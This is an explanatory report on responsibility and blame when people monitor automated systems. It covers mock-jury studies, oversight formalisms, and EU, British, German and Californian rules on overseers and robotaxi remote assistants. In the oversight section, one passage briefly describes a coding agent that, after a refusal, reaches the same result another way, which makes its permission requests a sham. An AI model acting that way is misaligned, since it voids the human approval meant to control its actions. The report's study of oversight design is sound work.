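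| Study by Awad and colleagues | Participants | Extra blame for the person, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Both drivers fail to avoid a pedestrian | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2. The same, compared with cars that have one driver | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3. The car must hit either one person or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4. Realistic newspaper articles about a crash | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5. Study 4 repeated with a national sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

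The first three studies combine ratings of blame and causation. The fifth is the best guide to what Americans in general think, and its result is by far the smallest among cases where both drivers clearly made a mistake. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.003), and 33 of 40 demographic groups blamed the person more on average. But participants gave both drivers about two thirds of the maximum rating, and a difference of 2.6 points is too small to matter much in a single case. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may put too little pressure on carmakers, which seems a large conclusion to draw from this result.

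These results also qualify Elish's claim that blame falls on the nearest operator. Across the five studies, people did not consistently blame the second driver, who had the last chance to act, more or less than the first. Being human seems to have increased blame slightly, whichever role the person had.

Awad and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that drivers who expect the public to blame the machine might deliberately leave its mistakes uncorrected. This is a version of the worry that people take less care when they have an excuse. According to the study's results, however, people would usually put more of the blame on a driver who did this.

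### Handoffs from machines and from people

Avery found a much larger tendency to blame the driver. He told 30 people about a semi-autonomous car whose software hands control to the driver when it can't handle a situation. They read 16 accident reports that varied how often the driver had to take over, how difficult the situation was, and how long after the handoff the crash happened. They then rated who was at fault from 0 (definitely the driver) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average rating was 12.5, and no report averaged above 28. The overall average was about 2.5 standard deviations below the midpoint (Cohen's d), which is a very large effect.

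Other groups of 30 gave almost the same answer when the alternative to the driver was the AI's developers (12.5) or the company that created it (15.4). Another 35 people answered separate questions about fault, blame, legal liability and several kinds of cause, and their answers hardly differed between questions.

This experiment shows that people blamed the driver, but not that they were wrong to. Participants read that the AI had proved reliable in testing and on real roads. In some of the reports, the driver had been in control for half an hour or more before the crash, so blaming the driver seems sensible in those cases. The experiment also didn't include a version in which one person handed control to another.

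Avery's next experiment included that comparison, in a different setting. The 130 participants read about a judge who followed a recommendation to set bail at $40,000, when about $5,000 would have been more usual. The defendant couldn't pay and spent a significant time in jail before the charges were dismissed, and researchers later concluded that the decision might have been racially biased. Half the participants read that the recommendation came from an AI, and half that it came from a human expert. They rated who was to blame on a scale from 0 (definitely the judge) to 100 (definitely the adviser), and the average was 37.6 for the AI and 46.8 for the expert. So people blamed the judge more when the adviser was a machine, with a small to medium effect (d = 0.41, p = 0.02).

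Avery's explanation is that people don't think a machine can do wrong, and that judgements about wrongdoing affect judgements about causes. He cites an experiment by the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, in which a receptionist runs out of pens after an administrative assistant, who was allowed to take them, and a professor, who wasn't, each took one. People said that the professor had caused the shortage. In the bail experiment, participants rated the moral capacity of the judge at 63, the human expert at 50 and the AI at 18, and they tended to put more fault on whoever they rated higher.

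The participants may also have been judging reasonably. A judge can question a human expert about their reasons, but a machine's reasons are harder to examine, so the judge may have to check its recommendation more carefully. If so, following a bad recommendation from a machine could be slightly worse than following one from a human expert.

Avery also tested whether teaching people about handoffs changes their judgement. He gave 80 new participants the story about the AI and the judge, and told half of them about research showing that handoffs put the recipient at a disadvantage. The average rating rose from 38.3 to 49.4, close to equal fault (d = 0.48, p = 0.04).

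This is encouraging, but participants were told outright that handoffs set people up for failure, which comes close to telling them what to answer. With 40 people in each group, the true average after the lesson could plausibly be from about 40 to 58. The same lesson might lead jurors to excuse too much. A jury in a case like Vasquez's would need to hear both that attentive people miss failures and that this doesn't explain why someone was watching television.

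### Radiologists who disagree with AI

Mock-jury studies of radiologists also raise the question of how people judge someone who disagrees with a machine that turns out to be right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists and decided whether each was liable. One radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and the other had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest.

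In the brain case, the radiologist missed the same bleed in every version of the story. Just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI, half when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three quarters when the AI had found it.

The higher figure may be fair. A radiologist who misses a bleed after a warning has had a better chance to find it, and jurors might judge the radiologist the same way if the warning had come from a colleague. None of the five versions of the story included a human colleague, so they can't show whether people give a machine's warning too much weight.

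A warning deserves less weight the more often it is wrong. In an invented example, one scan in 50 shows a bleed, and the AI flags 90 per cent of scans with a bleed and 10 per cent of those without. Out of 5,000 scans, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 490. More than five flags in six are false alarms, and a radiologist who disagrees with one is usually right. A juror who hears only that the AI found this bleed can't know how often its flags are wrong.

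When the AI had also missed the bleed, telling jurors how often its all-clear was wrong reduced the share who sided with the patient from half to one third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and that error rates correct that assumption. The figures may also have reminded jurors that some bleeds are hard to see.

In a follow-up study, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026). In one version, the radiologist examined the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist examined it both before and after seeing the result. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 75 per cent of those who read about a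 single examination sided with the patient (106 of 142), compared with 53 per cent of those who read about two (74 of 140).

The mistake and the injury were again the same, but here the difference seems reasonable, because fault depends on how carefully somebody worked, and forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer is a real precaution. The risk is that hospitals adopt the second examination for its effect on juries, whether or not it helps patients.

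*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) varied whether a doctor agreed with an AI separately from which treatment the doctor chose. The doctor gave a cancer patient either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, which an AI had either recommended or advised against, and the patient came to harm. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7.

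In a study of 1,202 American adults, a doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.45 if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if it had not. For the non-standard dose, the scores were 5.16 and 4.74. Agreeing with the AI raised the score by about 0.4 points whichever dose the doctor gave. This broadly matches the result of *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an earlier study of 2,000 American adults. The later study also included 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts where American courts use juries. These physicians rated a doctor who accepted the AI's advice to give the standard dose at 6.03 and one who rejected it at 5.31, so expertise did not remove the penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

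These effects are modest, but they give reviewers a reason to approve whatever the machine suggests. Grayson Baird, who worked on both American radiology studies, says that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI because disagreeing will count against them if they are wrong. Patients then face unnecessary tests and anxiety. Reviewers already tend to follow wrong suggestions, as the mammogram experiment showed, and fear of blame makes them more likely to do so. An organisation that employs people to check a machine should protect those who disagree with it carefully and turn out to be wrong.

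### Why some studies find more blame for the machine

Other researchers have found that people judge machines more harshly. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* describes experiments on semi-autonomous car crashes that Peng Liu and colleagues published in 2021. People blamed the automated system and its manufacturer for a crash the system caused more than they blamed a human driver for a crash the driver caused. They also thought victims of system-caused crashes should receive more compensation, and judged those crashes more severe and less acceptable even when the injuries were the same. Liu's team attributes this to the stronger negative feelings that such crashes provoke.

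Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what participants were asked. Liu's participants compared crashes with a single cause, either the machine or the person. In the results where Awad's participants blamed the person more, the person and the machine had both failed in the same crash. Someone can be more shocked by a machine's failure than by a person's and still blame the person more when both fail.

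The Key Largo jury did something like this when it held the driver more responsible than Tesla but still ordered Tesla to pay punitive damages. One verdict can't confirm a theory, and the jury heard evidence about Tesla's conduct that none of the experiments included.

The difference in design doesn't fully explain the different results. Awad and colleagues also tested crashes in which only one driver made a mistake, and they found no reliable difference in blame between human and machine drivers, whereas Liu's team found more blame for the machine. The two studies used different stories and questions, and their participants may have felt differently about automation. We can't conclude that people are always biased against the human.

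All of these invented cases end in harm, so they can't show how people would judge an equally careless monitor when no harm occurred, although under a fair standard both monitors would be judged the same.

### Having a choice and feeling responsible

An organisation that wants a monitor to take responsibility also needs to know when the monitor will feel responsible. Faas and colleagues tested this with 274 people who watched ten videos of a delivery drone getting into trouble. In each video, a sound signalled a handoff, and the participant had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. The screen always showed six actions, but for some participants an AI system had blocked all but four, two or one of them as unsafe. The AI always left the correct action available in the first nine videos, but in the last video every action led to a crash.

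People with only one available action felt that they were less responsible, had known less and had less effect on the outcome than people with two, four or six. Those with two or more actions felt about equally responsible. People with a single option also made the best decisions, but reducing the choices from six to four or two did not significantly improve decisions.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening a person's sense of responsibility, as long as the person still has a meaningful choice. But safety improved only when no real choice remained, and the researchers ask whether a person should be there at all in that case.

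No participant could have saved the drone in the last video, yet those who had several buttons to choose from felt more responsible than those with one. The appearance of choice may be enough to make people accept responsibility for something they couldn't control. However, people with several options had also made mistakes in earlier videos, and may have been thinking of crashes they had caused. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because participants answered the questions about responsibility only once, at the end.

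A monitor can feel responsible without being at fault. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer pseudo-choices, which let the monitor select something but not prevent the harm. The option to reject every action was a pseudo-choice because it could not resolve the situation, and participants used it in fewer than 2 per cent of decisions. Monitors with only pseudo-choices may feel guilty after a crash, and may even accept the blame, but they are not at fault, because they had no control over the outcome.

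## Who is responsible under the law?

The law may treat a monitor as being in charge even if they had no real influence over the outcome. Legislators can avoid this by requiring companies to give monitors real influence, or by making companies legally responsible for what the machine does. Recent laws in Europe and the United States do some of both, but they differ a good deal in what they require of the monitor.

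### Which arrangements give a person real influence?

A rule that requires a human in the loop may not specify what that person must be able to change. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the theory of computation to distinguish the different roles the person could have. It models the system as an oracle machine, a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the oracle) a question and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person, who may answer wrongly.

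What matters is whether the answer makes any difference. Suppose R(a) is the set of final results that the machine can still reach after the person gives answer a. The question is a "real query" if at least two possible answers, a and b, leave different results open:

R(a) ≠ R(b)

The person can also answer "stop", which ends the process without a result, but this doesn't count towards making a query real. That gives three main arrangements:

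- In trivial monitoring, the machine makes no real queries. The person can only stop it or let it continue.
- In endpoint action, the machine makes one real query at the end, and the person's answer is the result.
- In involved interaction, the machine makes more than one real query, possibly with no fixed limit.

A driver who can only accept or reject the one route that a navigation system proposes is trivially monitoring it. Choosing from several routes is endpoint action. Also helping decide the departure time, stops and type of road as the plan develops is involved interaction. In theory, one choice at the end could replace a series of questions, but replacing 20 yes-or-no questions would require a list of 2^20 routes, or about a million, which nobody could read.

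The definition helps detect sham approval. A coding agent's request for permission is not a real query if the agent can respond to a refusal by reaching the same result another way. The remote assistant in Austin answered a real query, because the car's next action depended on the reply.

The name "trivial monitoring" is misleading for vehicles, since stopping may be all that safety requires. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the power to stop is crucial. They also put Uber's test car in this category, although its safety driver could steer. The definition covers only what the person's response can change, not whether they have time to respond, so Chiodo and colleagues combine it with a list of ways oversight can fail because of the machine, the workflow, the interface, the person or outside pressures such as unreasonable laws.

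They favour involved interaction because people learn something about what the machine is doing from each question. In software development, however, Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands after 50 or more requests. A person who is asked more questions has more power but probably gives each one less attention.

Chiodo and colleagues also describe a trade-off they consider unavoidable. When a person makes one decision at the end, their contribution is easy to identify. After a long exchange with the software, investigators may have a record of all the person's answers and still not know which one caused the harm. Rerunning the software with a different answer would sometimes settle this, but it may also change all the later questions. For the remaining cases, they suggest learning from British asbestos litigation. Workers had developed cancer after several employers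 exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could prove which exposure had caused the disease, so the court made employers liable in proportion to the exposure they had caused.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, divides responsibility for overseeing high-risk AI systems between the providers that develop them (Article 14) and the deployers that use them (Article 26). High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone should get credit.

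Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. These requirements go further than trivial monitoring, because an overseer who can reverse a decision can change the result. Chiodo and colleagues also think trivial monitoring alone would not satisfy Article 14, but they object that the law does not specify which arrangement companies should use instead.

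Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. It sets no maximum workload or minimum time per case. Still, an employer would find it hard to argue that someone with 1.2 seconds per decision, like Cigna's doctors, has the necessary support. Breaking either article can lead to a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher). The fines apply to organisations, and neither article creates a penalty for an overseer who misses an error.

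Article 14 also requires the provider to make it possible for overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), doubt that awareness is enough. People over-rely on a machine partly because of its design and partly because of their working conditions, which the provider has little control over. A provider might try to comply by putting a warning in the manual, but that wouldn't help a reviewer with 500 cases to finish by evening.

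Laux and Ruschemeier also consider the rule hard to enforce. Approving a wrong recommendation doesn't prove automation bias, because the reviewer might have made the same mistake alone. They propose that the EU's technical standards, which companies can follow to show that they comply, should refer to current research on how people work with AI. This seems more promising than a warning, since developers who knew that coding agents could be dangerous didn't report being more careful. A standard could, for example, require companies to run the planted-error tests that Kasneci and Kasneci suggest.

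Nobody can yet judge how well these articles work. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how organisations use them, as in hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The Act leaves cars largely to separate vehicle regulations, so Articles 14 and 26 do not directly protect the people who monitor robotaxis.

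### Does requiring oversight make bad systems acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. These policies rely on officials to notice when an algorithm is wrong and overrule it, but research suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably.

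If he is right about that, the requirement fails to help and can also do harm. An agency that wants to use a flawed algorithm can answer its critics by pointing out that an official has the final say, which makes the algorithm seem safe enough to adopt. If it then harms somebody, responsibility shifts to that front-line official, who has to explain the decision even though other people chose and built the algorithm.

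Green wants an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, rather than simply remove the official. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted it.

But his criticism applies best to rules that require a human and nothing else. If the law also requires the employer to support that human, a regulator can enforce that duty. Inspectors can ask how long reviewers spend on each case, what training they had and what happens to those who often disagree with the machine. Courts can also consider what determined a decision, not just who formally made it. Under Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, people generally have a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case, which concerned a German credit-scoring company, the EU's highest court applied this to the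 score itself where lenders relied heavily on it, even though the lenders formally made the decision.

This reply only partly succeeds. An employer could provide training, time and authority, and its reviewers might still miss most errors, as inexperienced radiologists did when an AI gave them wrong advice. A regulator would then have little to object to under Article 26, whereas Green's rule would require the employer to find out beforehand whether its reviewers catch errors. A law could require both support for overseers and a test of whether they catch errors. Green's proposal of public review is harder to extend to private companies, because they rarely put their software to a public vote.

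### Britain

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings, ready to intervene immediately. This excludes the situation Vasquez was in. A car that is safe only because somebody is watching the road therefore can't qualify as self-driving, and its driver is still an ordinary driver in law.

A car that does qualify may still have a "user-in-charge", someone who sits where they could drive but isn't driving. While the car drives itself, this person can't be prosecuted for offences that arise from the way it drives, such as speeding or running a red light. They are still responsible for things like insurance and must be fit to take over.

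If the car needs the user to drive, it must issue a clear demand and allow enough time for them to take control. The user's immunity lasts until that time runs out. A user who hasn't responded by then can be prosecuted for what the car does next, but the car must also be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond. Under the aviation rules that Elish criticised, an autopilot meets the requirements once it has given the pilot the specified time to respond. Britain's Act has a similar time limit, but does not let the company treat the user as the only safeguard.

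The company behind the technology, called the authorised self-driving entity, must ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally. Regulators can fine it or suspend its authorisation, and it commits a crime if it withholds important safety information or gives false information. If a vehicle has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. This duty falls on the operator as an organisation, which will presumably employ monitors to carry it out. The Act leaves most of the standards to later regulations, so it doesn't settle how many vehicles each monitor may look after.

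An injured person doesn't have to wait for anyone to sort out these responsibilities. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays for an accident that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Most of the 2024 Act needs further regulations before it can operate. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to complete them in the second half of 2027 and would allow small commercial pilots without a safety driver from spring 2026. On that timetable, no court has yet tested the user's immunity.

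### Germany

Germany's law on driverless vehicles in approved areas, in force since July 2021, defines the monitor's job in more detail. Each vehicle must have a technical supervisor, a person who can remotely switch it off and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously. Instead, the vehicle must detect when it has reached its limits, put itself in a safe state, propose a way to continue and send the data the supervisor needs to assess the proposal.

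The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if that data is good enough to judge it and the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger anyone. They must also switch the vehicle off when its systems indicate that this is necessary, and contact the passengers if it has stopped because of a problem. A supervisor who can't see enough to decide therefore has a legal reason to refuse, which is useful when their employer wants the car to get moving.

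To operate in Germany, the vehicle must also check any manoeuvre that the supervisor specifies and refuse it if it would endanger people. American companies describe this ability as a feature of their software. Such a check would not necessarily have stopped the car in Austin.

The vehicle's keeper, usually the operating company, must ensure that the supervisor's tasks are done, and it is liable for injuries even without fault. Supervisors need a technical qualification and a driving licence. They can be personally liable for negligence, but the keeper must buy insurance that covers them. Germany thus places more explicit duties on the monitor than Britain does, but they are specific, and the law requires a vehicle that allows the monitor to fulfil them. A separate ordinance, in force since December 2025, covers remote driving and treats the distant person as a driver.

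### American states

States made most of the American rules, and few covered remote operators when Senator Edward J. Markey began his investigation. In February 2026, only Florida required remote operators to be in the United States, according to a letter from his office.

California has since passed a law, SB 1246, whose history shows how much the definition of the job matters. The first versions treated remote assistants and remote drivers alike. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), the March version required both to be in the United States and hold a California licence. It also required at least one of them for every three robotaxis carrying passengers, with a penalty of $5,000 for each violation. A company would have needed 100 people on duty for every 300 robotaxis in California, compared with about seven at Waymo's worldwide ratio.

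The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that drivers and assistants do very different work, and that the ratio ignored how often vehicles need help. The second objection is a good one, because one person for every three cars is wasteful if the cars rarely need advice and dangerous if someone has to watch all three continuously. An amendment described in the California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* loosened the ratio to one to five. By July the bill no longer included a ratio, but the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) pointed out that it still contained a definition it no longer used.

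Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2028. Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). This binding rule doesn't cover remote assistants, so Waymo can continue to use agents in the Philippines. But the legislature still declares in its findings, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), that public safety requires people who provide "remote input", including assistants, to be in the United States.

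The law is stricter about staffing. A manufacturer must have enough remote staff to respond immediately to every call or incident for which a vehicle requests their support. The rule's only exception is for wider telecommunications failures outside the manufacturer's control, so dark traffic lights would not excuse another backlog like San Francisco's. No company can literally guarantee an immediate response every time, but the rule holds the company that sets staffing levels responsible, not the agent handling the requests. It also lets companies reduce requests by improving their software, which a fixed ratio of staff to vehicles wouldn't reward.

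A related rule requires enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions, but the manufacturer estimates that number in its own planning, which makes the rule less demanding than it looks. California already requires a remote human operator to answer the emergency services' telephone line within 30 seconds, but officials reportedly spent 53 minutes on hold during the blackout.

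A violation is not a crime, but city and county lawyers can seek up to $10,000 per vehicle when one blocks emergency workers for more than 30 minutes, according to The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). Manufacturers must report how quickly their technicians reach incidents on the road, and the state will publish summaries. The March version would also have made them report how often remote staff exercised control, but the reporting duties in the final law do not include this. All seven companies refused to give Markey a similar figure.

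### Markey's request and federal bills

Markey (2026) asked the federal regulator on March 31 to investigate, but conceded that remote assistants are not inherently unsafe and may be an important safeguard. His office also promised a bill on where remote staff work, what qualifications they need, how long signals may take to reach them and what companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He does not appear to have introduced it by November 2026.

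Other bills deal with parts of the problem. Markey's AV Safety Data Act, introduced in January, would require companies to report miles travelled, injuries and unplanned stops, according to Capitol Releases (2026). Data on unplanned stops would give some indication of how often vehicles get stuck, but not how often people help them. In August, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill that would require a permanent emergency hotline and federal standards for how driverless vehicles support emergency workers. The Legal 500 considers the bill unlikely to advance in this Congress.

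The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in the House in February, could undo many of the states' rules. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee examined in April would have overridden all state and local laws on automated vehicles. If Congress passed it without strong federal rules on remote staff, companies would have fewer duties towards them than California now imposes.

| Law | What it requires of the monitor | What it requires of the company | When it applies |
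|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No penalty for missing an error | A system that people can understand, override and stop, and overseers with competence, training, authority and support | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Britain, person in the car | To be fit to drive and take over in time when the car demands it | A car that drives safely and legally, and copes if the user doesn't respond | Full implementation planned for late 2027 |
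| Britain, no person in charge | Left largely to later regulations | A licensed operator that detects and responds to problems | Full implementation planned for late 2027 |
| Germany | To assess manoeuvres, switch the vehicle off when necessary and contact passengers | A vehicle that refuses dangerous manoeuvres, a qualified supervisor and insurance | Since July 2021 |
| California | A valid licence and a US location for remote drivers only | Enough staff to respond immediately to vehicles | July 2028 |

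### If the software is the driver, what is the assistant?

Robotaxi companies generally say that the software is the driver, that remote assistants only advise it, and that it can reject bad advice. This position has some merit. Assistants can't steer the car, and they see less than its sensors detect, so it would be unfair to treat them as if they had been driving.

In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman argues that this position lets companies avoid accountability. An assistant may have to decide whether a traffic light is red, whether a shape in a crosswalk is a person, or whether a car can safely move after a crash. A wrong answer can kill somebody, even if the assistant cannot steer the car. In January 2024, a Waymo car went through a red light after a remote worker gave it an incorrect command, and a moped rider with a green light fell and slid. Nobody reported an injury.

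The journalist Junko Yoshida, in *Remote Operators and Their Accountability*, reports Koopman's explanation of why the label matters in court. A victim can sue a careless human driver for negligence, but if the software is the driver, the victim may have to prove that the product was defective, which is slower and more expensive. The software may not have a defect if it sent the assistant a sensible question and followed the answer, and the company can argue that the assistant was not responsible for safety. Koopman fears that the victim would then have nobody to hold responsible, especially if the assistant works abroad for a contractor.

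That outcome is possible but far from certain. American employers are ordinarily liable for their employees' negligence at work, and a court doesn't have to accept a company's description of a job. A victim could argue that someone who tells a car whether a light is red owes a duty of care to the people crossing in front of the car. The case is harder to make if that person is a contractor or works in a foreign office. A clear statute would spare the victim from having to establish the duty.

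Koopman would hold the manufacturer responsible for negligent driving whenever its software is in control, even when the software accepts bad advice. If the software can't handle a situation, it should hand over completely to a qualified human driver. He opposes putting most of the blame on assistants because they would become a moral crumple zone, but he wants the law to be able to hold them accountable if they are negligent or reckless. He would have states require assistants to hold a licence and work in a specified jurisdiction, and require companies to keep training records and logs that identify who handled each request.

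These proposals are in some tension. A log that identifies the assistant helps investigators reconstruct a crash, but it also helps a company that wants to blame the assistant. The other proposals depend on the rule that the manufacturer pays, because under that rule blaming the assistant would not reduce what the company owes the victim.

Some companies have accepted part of this responsibility. Lars Moravy, a Tesla vice president, told a Senate committee in February 2026 that Tesla would take responsibility for a "software error" much as a driver does, according to SlashGear's *Tesla And Waymo Push Back On Robotaxi Critics*. Taken literally, his statement doesn't cover errors by Tesla's remote staff, even when they are driving the vehicle.

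Bryant Walker Smith told the same hearing that the companies that develop and deploy these vehicles "are the drivers", as CBS News' *Tesla and Waymo executives defend the safety of self-driving cars* reports. If the company is the driver, it is responsible for an assistant's wrong reply as well as for a software fault, and the victim doesn't have to prove which caused the crash. The company could still discipline an assistant who approved requests without looking at them. But it would also have to pay for mistakes made by careful assistants, which would give it a reason to measure how often those mistakes happen.

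## Can a monitoring job be designed so that a person can do it?

A company that has to pay for its monitors' mistakes has a reason to prevent them. The most dependable ways to do so require the least attention from the monitor.

### Make lapses harmless

A machine with a safe stop by default goes into a harmless state whenever its software can't determine what to do or nobody answers its request, and it stays there until a person lets it continue. A lapse of attention then causes a delay rather than deaths. The same idea works for software. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that AI systems take no action when the source of an instruction is unclear. They would automate low-risk actions, have a person confirm medium-risk ones after seeing the evidence, and require an independent check for high-risk ones. This should leave people with far fewer requests to read.

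Uber's test car worked the other way round. Its one-second pause before braking left it depending on the driver at the worst possible moment.

In the earlier example, 1,000 monitors face 1,000 dangerous failures a year and miss 100. If a safe stop handled 95 per cent of the failures without human help, only 50 would reach the monitors. They would still miss 10 per cent of those, or five a year. To get the same result by improving attention alone, the company would have to cut each monitor's inattention from 200 hours a year to ten.

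The real improvement would probably be smaller, because each monitor would now see a dangerous failure only once in 20 years. If this rarity raised the miss rate four-fold, as in the baggage-screening experiment, the monitors would miss 20 failures a year, which is still far fewer than 100. The 95 per cent figure is invented, so a company would have to measure its own.

A safe stop can also go wrong. *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* (Koopman, 2025) gives the example of a Cruise robotaxi that hit a pedestrian and then dragged her. For safety reasons, Cruise had designed the car to move after a crash, but the software did not allow for a person trapped underneath, and the car didn't wait for remote staff before moving. Standing still can be dangerous too, as when stopped cars delayed the ambulance crew during the San Francisco blackout. Some machines, such as an airliner in flight, have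 no harmless state. A machine also won't stop for a failure that its software doesn't detect.

### Have the machine ask for help

If a machine alerts the monitor when it needs help, the monitor doesn't have to watch for trouble. Robotaxi companies already use this design, which lets one agent serve about 43 cars.

This arrangement fails when the software is wrong but signals no uncertainty. Koopman argues that many robotaxi incidents happen because the car did not detect that it should request help. For example, cars from two companies have driven into freshly poured concrete because the construction markings were too unlike those in their training data. A company can measure how often this happens by checking, after each dangerous failure, whether the car had requested help beforehand. If 200 of 1,000 failures came without a request, staff who only answer requests could prevent at most 80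 per cent of the 1,000, however attentive they were.

Designers can make the cars request help more often, but each request takes staff time and may delay a trip. Koopman warns that counting requests harms safety if managers push to reduce them. He adds that more cautious cars need more spare staff for events like a power cut.

Help may also come too late. Koopman thinks the often-quoted ten seconds may be enough for a driver who is ready to take over on an empty highway, but someone who takes over in the middle of an emergency might need 45 seconds or a minute. These are his estimates, not measurements. Even at 25 miles an hour, a car travels about 500 metres in 45 seconds. He concludes that a person who drives only occasionally may be able to help reliably only after the car has reached a stable state. A car that relies on asking for help therefore needs to be able to bring itself to a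 safe stop first.

### Keep the person active

People who do some of the work themselves notice more of the machine's failures afterwards. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people monitor automated engine instruments in a flight simulation while also steering and managing fuel. They caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. One group then took over the engine task for ten minutes. In a second group, only those who had been monitoring poorly took it over. Both groups caught significantly more failures after the automation resumed.

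This is encouraging because it took only ten minutes of manual work. But the experiment ended about 40 minutes later, so it can't show how long the benefit lasts. Its failures were also frequent enough for researchers to count. A company that wanted to give manual work only to inattentive monitors would first have to identify them, which is difficult if real failures happen once a year.

*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* describes a more flexible version, in which software does less when things are quiet and more when they are busy. This is meant to keep the operator's workload within a suitable range, because too little work can be as disastrous as too much. But every switch moves tasks between the software and the operator, and an operator who loses track of which tasks are theirs may leave one undone.

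A safety driver could stay active by driving manually for ten minutes in every hour, but a remote assistant who has no way to steer can't do this. Feng's team at North Carolina State University proposes that remote operators follow their vehicles closely, which would keep them active in another way. Feng told NC State that operators can monitor two vehicles very well but do significantly worse with four. At two cars each, Waymo would need 1,500 people on duty for its 3,000 cars instead of about 70. Even two may be too many if the cars are close together, since an erratic third vehicle could endanger both at once.

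The team has not yet tested this approach but hopes to, with operators who oversee several vehicles in simulations or controlled environments. Until then, nobody knows how long an operator could sustain it, or whether anticipating problems would make up for the boredom.

### Limit the length and load of a watch

Under EU rules, airport screeners should normally look at X-ray images of cabin baggage for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least ten minutes away from them, according to CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security. Screeners usually rotate to another position at the checkpoint, so the airport still gets useful work from them. Rotation is harder to organise when they work in a remote room. If screeners only rested during the ten minutes, an airport would need three people to keep two screens covered.

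The 20-minute limit on baggage screening probably comes from laboratory research on vigilance rather than studies of baggage screening, and tests with real screeners only partly support it. *Why stop after 20 minutes?* describes a simulation in which screeners worked for an hour with or without ten-minute breaks. Detection didn't fall in either group, though the screeners who took breaks felt less distress.

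Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, then tested longer sessions at a working airport for four months. In their study, 22 screeners worked for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. In the longer sessions, detection stayed steady over time when the load was low or average, but fell when screeners had a lot of images per minute, because they sped up. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found the same pattern. Among screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute, detection fell from 94 to 92 per cent after 20 minutes and to 87 per cent after 30, so the share they missed more than doubled.

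A limit on load therefore seems at least as important as a limit on time. Buser and colleagues suggest that regulators consider allowing sessions of 30 or 40 minutes. But their screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and sessions lasted about 35 minutes on average. The people still working after 50 minutes were probably those who felt able to continue. The airport also inserted images of weapons into the images of bags, so screeners had something to find more often than most people in monitoring jobs do.

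Another way to share the work is to employ a second person, as Uber did until 2017. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of failures and their lapses are unrelated, only 1 per cent of failures will get past both of them, or ten a year in the example. But two people on the same dull road at 4 am are likely to lose concentration together, and each may assume that the other is watching. If the second person misses half of the failures that the first misses, 50 a year will get past both, ten times as many as with the safe stop, and the wage bill will have doubled.

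### Plant failures and see who catches them

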